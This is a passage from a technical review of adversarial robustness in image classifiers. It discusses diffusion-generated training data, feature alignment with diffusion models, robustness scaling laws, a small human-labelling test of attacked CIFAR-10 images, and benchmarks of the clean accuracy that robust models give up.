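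A second explanation is that the generator's design contains correct assumptions about images, which the classifier learns from the generated samples. In the Gaussian model worked through earlier, every coordinate of the class centre was 1, and learning from a single example gave a robust error of about 72%. If a generator estimates each coordinate separately, its estimate of the centre is that example, so averaging millions of its samples only recovers the example and gives the same 72% error. If the generator is instead designed on the assumption that all the coordinates are equal, it can estimate their common value accurately from the same example, and averaging 25 of its samples makes the robust error negligible.

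Both of these imaginary generators provide unlimited distinct examples, but only the one with a useful assumption reduces the error. Comparisons of real generators fit this account. DDPM and BigGAN were trained on the same originals and supplied the same number of images, yet DDPM improved robust accuracy by about four times as much. In *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Xing, Song and Cheng reach a compatible result by statistical analysis, finding that a good generator can help greatly against strong attacks and that a poor one still helps to some extent.

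The third explanation is regularisation, since a large and varied training set makes individual images harder to memorise. In Wang and colleagues' table, a million generated images raised robust accuracy at the end of training by 18.2 points. Early stopping, which limits robust overfitting, recovers 9.1 of those points without any new images. Rebuffi and colleagues' CutMix result suggests that altering the original images could recover another 3. That leaves about 6 points that known regularisers do not explain.

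Some of the benefit seems to overlap with that of regularisation. Once Rebuffi and colleagues had included DDPM images, CutMix gave no further gain on the smaller network and only 0.62 points on the larger one. When Wang and colleagues used a million EDM images, none of five additional image augmentations improved robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

Varying the number of images from one generator cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each new image both fills a gap and makes memorisation harder. Wang and colleagues also noticed that accuracy on the training images fell as the synthetic set grew, and inferred that EDM produces images that are hard to classify robustly. Accuracy could equally have fallen because the network could no longer memorise its training set. Other work cited by Huang and colleagues found diffusion images easier to classify than real ones.

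### Aligning a classifier with a diffusion model

Huang and colleagues also used the internal features that the diffusion model computes to remove noise from an image. These features describe the image's content. Simple classifiers built on such features, like those in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), had lost much of their robustness under stronger tests, so Huang and colleagues used the features only to guide adversarial training. They call this method diffusion representation alignment.

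For each training image $x$, they add a little noise and record the diffusion model's features, $h^{\mathrm{diff}}$. They also attack $x$ to get $x'$ and record the classifier's features, $h^{\mathrm{cls}}(x')$. A small extra network $g$ translates between the two kinds of feature, and training minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}-\lambda\,\cos\!\big(g(h^{\mathrm{cls}}(x')),\,h^{\mathrm{diff}}\big),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, the cosine measures how closely the two lists of features point in the same direction, and λ is 1.2. The classifier's features under attack should therefore resemble the diffusion model's features for the unattacked image. The diffusion model stays fixed and plays no part once training is over, so it adds no randomness or computation when the classifier is used.

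On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, alignment helped at every size of synthetic set. The networks differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row isolate its effect:

| Generated images | Network | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 71.31% | 72.03% |

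The benefit was largest without generated images, which suggests that the two uses of the diffusion model partly overlap. Alignment also raised clean accuracy in every row, by 4.56 points in the first and by 0.73 to 1.20 points in the others.

On ImageNet at 4/255, they generated 4 million images and tested each part separately:

| Network | Neither | Alignment only | Generated images only | Both |
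|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 49.40% | 51.77% | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| Vision transformer | 51.62% | 52.95% | 54.88% | 55.53% |

Alignment alone improved ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, by 2.37 points, and generated images alone improved it by 4.94. Using both improved it by 7.02 points, nearly the sum of the separate gains. For the transformer, alignment added only 0.65 points when generated images were also used. Both networks started from DINOv3 weights, which were trained on a much larger image collection than ImageNet, so these results do not show what ImageNet's images alone can support.

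Huang and colleagues then examined how each part changed the classifier. They ordered the directions in its feature space by how much the features vary along them, and counted how many the classifier needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it needed 14. Adding only generated images reduced this to 11, adding only alignment raised it to 42, and adding both gave 15. They conclude that generated images concentrate the information used for classification in fewer directions, while alignment spreads it over more.

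This gives some support to the regularisation account, since a classifier that relies on fewer directions is in one sense simpler. Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality may not be the main reason generated data helps, but their evidence is indirect because they did not vary image quality. Wang and colleagues' experiment with denoising steps, however, shows that very poor images help much less.

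The alignment experiments also provide evidence that the generator's built-in assumptions help. Huang and colleagues trained a network with the same design as the feature-producing part of the diffusion model, but to classify noisy images instead of generating clean ones. Aligning with this network gave 62.62% robust accuracy, compared with 64.09% for aligning with the diffusion model and 63.35% for no alignment. Learning to generate images therefore produced more useful features than learning to classify noisy ones with the same network design.

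### The leading robust accuracies

The top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, higher than the 72.03% Huang and colleagues reported in February 2026. That entry was also trained on generated images. The 98 models that Bunzel collected from the leaderboard all date from 2024 or earlier, so the leaderboard may be missing newer results.

The highest published figure for ImageNet at 4/255 appears to be 71.0%, which AdvXL's largest network reached in 2024. That is more than 14 points above Huang and colleagues' 56.42%. AdvXL used a billion real web images, but its network was also much larger, so the lead cannot be attributed to the data alone.

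### More distinct images or more real information

The CIFAR-10 experiments with generated images test whether more distinct training images help, not whether more real information is needed. They vary the number of distinct images the classifier trains on while keeping the real information fixed at 50,000 labelled images. The results strongly support the claim that more distinct images help, provided the generator is good enough.

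These results also weaken the suggestion by Schmidt and colleagues that CIFAR-10 might be too small for any method to get much more than 47% accuracy under attack. Classifiers trained with generated images later exceeded 70% under a stronger attack, and the generators had learned from the same 50,000 images, so adversarial training on the originals alone had left much of their information unused.

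The benefit of generated images does not contradict the lower bound for the Gaussian model. That theorem covers every algorithm that learns from the original examples, including one that trains a generator on them and then uses its images to train a classifier. Generated images can help a learner get closer to the limit set by its real data and its assumptions, but they cannot change that limit.

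One of Wang and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing the second claim. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 of ImageNet's classes. They generated a million images for it twice, first with a generator trained only on TinyImageNet and then with one trained on all of ImageNet:

| Source of the million generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.56% | 21.56% |
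| Generator trained on TinyImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| Generator trained on ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

With the same number of generated images, the generator trained on more real photographs improved robust accuracy by 9.74 points, compared with 1.84 points for the other generator. The comparison is imperfect because the mixing ratios differed and because TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the larger generator might have trained on some of the test images. Clean accuracy also rose more, by 13.63 points compared with 2.06, so the additional real information improved more than robustness.

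## Scaling laws, human tests and comparisons of existing models

Most of the experiments with generated images changed one thing at a time, such as the number of images or the generator. A scaling law is a formula fitted to many training runs of different sizes, which researchers use to predict the results of runs too large to try. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They used the laws in choosing the network and training set for the model that led the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026. They also predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and tested whether people do better.

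### A formula for the loss

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, a standard convolutional design, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training images came from three generators at seven settings, with FIDs from 35.54 for the worst images to 1.65 for the best. The training sets ranged from 5 million to 100 million images, except at three of the settings, where the largest set had 30 million. Each network saw nearly all of its images only once, so a larger set meant both more distinct images and longer training, and the scaling law cannot separate their effects.

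They measured the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 test images attacked with 40 steps of PGD. Their main formula for it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E',$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. Here α and β are fitted exponents, unrelated to the step size and the TRADES weight in earlier formulas. The fit gave $A=6.69$, $\alpha=0.24$ and $\beta=0.23$, and made the other two quantities depend on image quality:

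$$B' = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

A larger network reduces $A/N^\alpha$ and more images reduce $B'/D^\beta$, but neither can reduce the floor, $E'$. Lower-quality images raise the floor and shrink the part that additional images can remove.

Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss to accuracy using a straight line fitted to their own results: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496$L$. The table applies both formulas to their best network, which had 366 million parameters and processed 500 million images. The last column shows what the formulas would give for the same network and number of images if the images were perfect, with an FID of zero.

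| Part of the loss | FID of 1.65 | FID of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Number of images | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| Floor | 0.561 | 0.480 |
| Total | 0.695 | 0.638 |
| Predicted accuracy under PGD | 73.7% | 78.0% |

The network's actual robust accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack, which typically gives a figure about 1 point lower than this PGD attack. The prediction was therefore close, although the network was larger than any used in the fit and trained on several times as many images. The test was imperfect because the training set included original CIFAR-10 images and repeated some of its 300 million distinct generated ones. The formula also predicted the losses for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

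### Dividing computation between the network and the images

Bartoldson and colleagues found that a training run takes about $7822\,ND$ floating-point operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of images. The usual estimate for a language model is $6ND$, where $D$ counts words or parts of words. The figure for images is larger partly because a convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions in the image. By their count, adversarial training also takes nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training. This is slightly less than the elevenfold estimate used earlier, because an attack step needs gradients only for the pixels, not the weights.

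For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}.$$

At that point, a small percentage increase in either $N$ or $D$ lowers the loss by the same amount. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

$$N \propto (\text{computation})^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \approx (\text{computation})^{0.48}, \qquad D \propto (\text{computation})^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)} \approx (\text{computation})^{0.52}.$$

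With ten times the computation, the best network is about 3.0 times as large ($10^{0.48}$) and trains on about 3.3 times as many images ($10^{0.52}$).

The best division of computation between the network and the images depends on image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated this division directly, by finding the run with the lowest loss at each level of computation. With their worst images, the exponents were 0.73 for the network and 0.27 for the images. With images from one of their best generators, they were 0.56 and 0.43. Poor images stop helping sooner, so more of the computation should go into the network.

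Bartoldson and colleagues found with every method they used that the previous record holder, the 267-million-parameter network of Wang and colleagues, was too large for the computation spent on it. They used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. A smaller network also needs less computation to run after training. They estimate that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more training computation if it is trained on about 2.2 times as many images.

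Another network, trained on 300 million generated images and no original ones, reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% robust accuracy. These results date from 2024, but nobody appears to have surpassed the best network's 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse, a modified version of that best network, scored slightly lower under an adapted attack.

In this law, $D$ counts images from generators trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 originals, so the law does not measure how much real data robustness requires. Bartoldson and colleagues say their advice to train smaller networks on more images is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robustness has a large sample complexity. But Bartoldson's group did not fit a matching law for ordinary training, so the exponent of 0.23 for images does not show that robustness needs more images than clean accuracy does.

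### The predicted ceiling

With unlimited computation and perfect images, the floor is 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 89.8%. With images from the best generator, the floor is 0.561, which limits robust accuracy to about 84%. Reaching 90% would therefore take better images as well as more computation.

Progress towards either limit would be slow. Ten times the computation, optimally divided, removes only about 24% of the loss above the floor, which would raise the accuracy of the network in the table by about 2.4 points. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 370 times the computation.

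Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 700 million times the computation used for their best network, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. With the rounded constants given above, the formula predicts 88.7% for that amount of computation.

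The ceiling depends heavily on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complicated formula, in which poor image quality limits the benefit of adding more images. This let them include the worst generator, which the simpler formula fitted badly. The more complicated formula gave a floor of 0.52 for perfect images, which corresponds to a ceiling of 86.8%. Both fits leave out small networks trained on large sets of good images, because these had higher losses than the formulas predicted. Including them in the simpler fit changes its ceiling only to 89.0%.

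Another of their methods has no ceiling at all. It fits a power law to the lowest loss at each level of computation, without a floor, so the predicted loss keeps falling towards zero. The table compares the three methods at $10^{25}$ operations, using images with an FID of 1.76. The accuracies come from applying the same straight line to each loss:

| Method | Predicted loss | Corresponding accuracy |
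|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 0.50 | 88% |
| Formula with a floor | 0.61 | 80% |
| Formula with a floor and a limit set by image quality | 0.63 | 79% |

The power law's prediction of 0.50 is below 0.56, the lowest value possible with these images under the simpler formula. The methods agree fairly well within the range of the experiments but differ by about 9 points at $10^{25}$ operations, so the data do not establish that a floor exists. Two of the three formulas include a floor by assumption, and the runs determine only its height.

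Converting loss to accuracy adds more uncertainty. The linear formula fitted the observed results very well ($R^2=0.98$), but it cannot hold at every loss, since it gives 126% accuracy at a loss of zero. By the formula, the best of the fitted runs had a loss of about 0.73 and an accuracy of about 71%. The predicted ceiling is almost 20 points higher, so it depends on extending the line beyond the fitted runs.

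The attack also stayed the same at every network size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns that experiments with fixed computation on a few model sizes support only limited conclusions, because scaling up the attack could change its success rate drastically. If a longer attack found more new failures on large networks than on small ones, the true benefit of scale would be smaller than the fitted estimate.

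### A separate study of computation

A few months earlier, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had found an even smaller benefit from computation. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the network size, the training loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the training set included a million generated images. They divided the runs into 19 bands by computation, took the best AutoAttack result in each band and fitted

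$$\text{robust accuracy} = 50.86 \times (\text{computation})^{0.01}.$$

Under this law, ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023, so a network at 60% would rise to 61.4%. The exponent is given to one significant digit and could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, so the gain could be between 0.7 and 2.1 points. The fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.76, was also looser than that of Bartoldson and colleagues' conversion line.

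Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million generated images, so additional computation went into larger networks, longer training or stronger training attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues increased the number of images along with the size of the network, and their scaling law predicts diminishing returns from increasing only one of the two. Debenedetti and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since robust accuracy grew considerably faster with computation when the training set included generated images.

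Their formula has no upper limit, so extrapolating it gives values above 100% once computation has grown by more than a factor of about $10^{22}$. Nobody would rely on the formula that far out, but it describes the observed range with a curve of a different shape from the one that gives a 90% limit.

Debenedetti and colleagues' best network reached a robust accuracy of 60.14%. They also repeated a published recipe with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58% but got only 59.92%, despite checking their code and settings carefully. According to their scaling law, closing that gap would take several hundred times as much computation. Training details that no scaling law includes can therefore matter more than a large change in scale. The researchers trained each configuration once and give no confidence intervals, so how much results normally vary between runs is unknown.

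### A test with people

If robust accuracy has a ceiling, one possible reason is that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people chose one of the ten classes for each attacked image and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

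On average, the people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images they were shown, and GPT-4 got 44% right. Bartoldson and colleagues then assumed that people would label all of the other 7,371 images correctly, because the network had. This gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole attacked test set.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. In one example, a horse had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images did not clearly show any object.

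The human test has serious weaknesses. All three participants belonged to the research team, and three is too few to estimate how much people vary. The 90.46% is probably too high for human robustness, because the participants may mislabel some of the 7,371 images they were not shown. The attack also targeted the network, so an attacker who could test changes on people might fool them more often.

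The figure also overstates how many human errors the attack caused. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack. Bartoldson and colleagues report that human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so people mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. Over the whole test set, these human mistakes account for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 percentage points between the human estimate and 100%.

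Bartoldson and colleagues note that the human estimate of 90.46% is close to their predicted ceiling, and treat each figure as support for the other. The agreement is weak evidence because their more complicated formula gives a ceiling of 86.8%, and the human figure depends on three raters and images made to fool one particular network.

### What invalid images mean for a fixed budget

Croce and colleagues chose the benchmark's budgets on the assumption that changes this small should not alter an image's true label. The human test suggests that 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images. The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set. Some may have been unclear from the start, but others that passed could probably be made invalid, because AutoAttack searches for mistakes by the network, not for changes in what people see.

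An L∞ budget limits how much each pixel can change but not the pattern of the changes. Brightening every pixel by 8/255 hardly affects a picture of a horse, but changes of the same size arranged along its edges and in its texture can make it look like another animal. In a 32×32 image, an animal's head may cover only a few dozen pixels, so few pixels need to change. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used in adversarial training can have this effect too. After ten PGD steps, one training image labelled "horse" looked like something between a horse and a dog, but adversarial training would still penalise the network for answering "dog".

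Robust accuracy requires the original label for every change within the budget, whatever the altered image looks like. A network that kept answering "horse" for a picture that now showed a dog would get credit for it. Invalid images therefore do not make a perfect score impossible, contrary to what Bartoldson and colleagues say. A perfect score is strictly impossible only if an attacker can turn two test images with different labels into the same picture.

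Researchers had already found this kind of error in robust networks. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) altered 100 MNIST digits within an L0 or L∞ limit so that people would see a different digit but the network's prediction would stay the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports a similar test with 40 human evaluators. In both papers, networks that were more robust to ordinary adversarial examples matched human labels less often on images whose true label had changed. Beyond some point, higher robust accuracy at a fixed budget can therefore mean that a network's prediction stays the same when the correct label changes.

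Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark. Their network's robust accuracy then rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, because its 7,371 correct answers are counted out of 9,273 images instead of 10,000. Estimated human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. Both figures had to rise, because the rule removes only images that the network got wrong and that people mostly got wrong too. The list of invalid images is also specific to one network, since an attack on another network would change the same originals differently. Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer attacks that produce only valid images, but that requires a better measure of what people see than any of the three norms.

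### Comparing pretrained models

Scaling experiments are expensive, so some researchers compare models that other teams have already trained. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified ImageNet images that a model got wrong after a change to the image.

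Zimmerli and colleagues altered colours and brightness at random, covered images with geometric patterns and added other objects. They also used existing collections of corrupted images and of drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet's classes. None of these images came from an optimisation-based attack, so the tests measure how well a model copes with unusual images, not whether a worst-case change exists. A model can do well on them and still fail on every image under PGD, just as the undefended CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard fails on every image under AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues say future work should test whether the trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

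When they looked at each factor separately, ten times as many training images went with an attack success rate about 3.2 percentage points lower, and ten times as many parameters with a rate about 13.4 points lower. But larger models tended to have larger training sets, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two. Fitting both factors together gave

$$\text{attack success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

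For models of equal size, ten times the data is associated with a reduction of only 0.46 points, about a seventh of the original estimate. The effect of model size hardly changes. Most of the apparent benefit of data in the simpler comparison therefore came from the larger models that are usually used with more data.

Even the joint formula does not isolate the effect of data, because the models also differ in design, training method and how carefully their images were chosen. DINOv2-G, which was trained without labels on 142 million selected images, had the lowest attack success rate at 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2-G's lower rate to data quality, but it was also trained with a different method.

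Comparisons within a model family are more informative. The four DINOv2 models were all trained on the same 142 million images, and the larger ones were more robust. CLIP models learn from images and their captions, and those of the same design were almost always more robust when trained on more images. More data therefore probably improves robustness on these tests, but a single slope fitted to 36 very different models gives a poor estimate of how much.

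Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2026), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether models that process images more like people are more robust. They ran AutoAttack, an optimisation-based attack, on 144 existing ImageNet models at budgets from 0.25/255 to 1/255. These budgets are far below the usual 4/255, which would have reduced most of the models' accuracy to almost zero and left no differences to compare.

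Average similarity to human behaviour explained 6% of the variation in robust accuracy at the smallest budget and essentially none at the largest. Similarity to activity in the visual areas of the brain explained 9% and 3%. Some individual measures, such as whether a model relies on shape more than texture, correlated more strongly with it. But Hoak and colleagues tested 105 measures at three budgets, and with that many comparisons some strong correlations will appear by chance.

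Hoak and colleagues also found that the most robust models formed a tight group with similar scores on the human-likeness measures, and concluded that a particular kind of similarity leads to robustness. Some of the models had undergone adversarial training, which could produce both the robustness and the similar scores. They left out seven models with a first layer that imitates the visual cortex, because gradient masking prevented AutoAttack from running on them. They suggest that earlier reports may have overstated those models' robustness for the same reason.

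### The clean accuracy given up for robustness

Bunzel's *VanillaBench* uses existing models to measure the cost of robustness. It covers 186 defended models from four RobustBench leaderboards. For each model, Bunzel looked up the published clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design or, if there was none, a related one. The table shows how many percentage points lower the defended models' clean accuracy was on average:

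| Data and budget | Defended models | Same or related design | Same design only | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |

The last column overstates how much clean accuracy robust models lose, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs and may have used far more training data. The columns that match designs are fairer but still imprecise, because Bunzel had to use a related design for 94 of the models. For example, Bunzel compared Wang and colleagues' robust 267-million-parameter WideResNet, which has 93.25% clean accuracy, with a much smaller ordinary WideResNet, which has 95.34%. The robust model therefore appears to have lost only 2.09 points. An ordinary network as large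 as the robust one might do better than 95.34%, especially if it also trained on 50 million generated images.

Old training recipes for the ordinary networks can also hide some of the accuracy lost to defences. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the accuracies of networks trained with their original recipes, although improved versions were available. Two defended models scored about 0.4 points higher than their ordinary counterparts, probably because of better training or an imperfect match rather than a benefit of robustness.

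A controlled experiment avoids these problems by training ordinary and robust networks on the same images. In Carmon and colleagues' experiment with 500,000 added images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points. That is close to Bunzel's average for CIFAR-10, but it is for one method from 2019. A similar comparison for the networks trained on hundreds of millions of generated images would show whether more data narrows the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust networks or only raises it for both.

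The most robust models lose less clean accuracy than the averages suggest. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ten most robust models had a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can reduce the loss further. One such combination, MixedNUTS, is listed on RobustBench with 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is about 2 points higher than that of Wang and colleagues' single network, and its robust accuracy is about 1 point lower.
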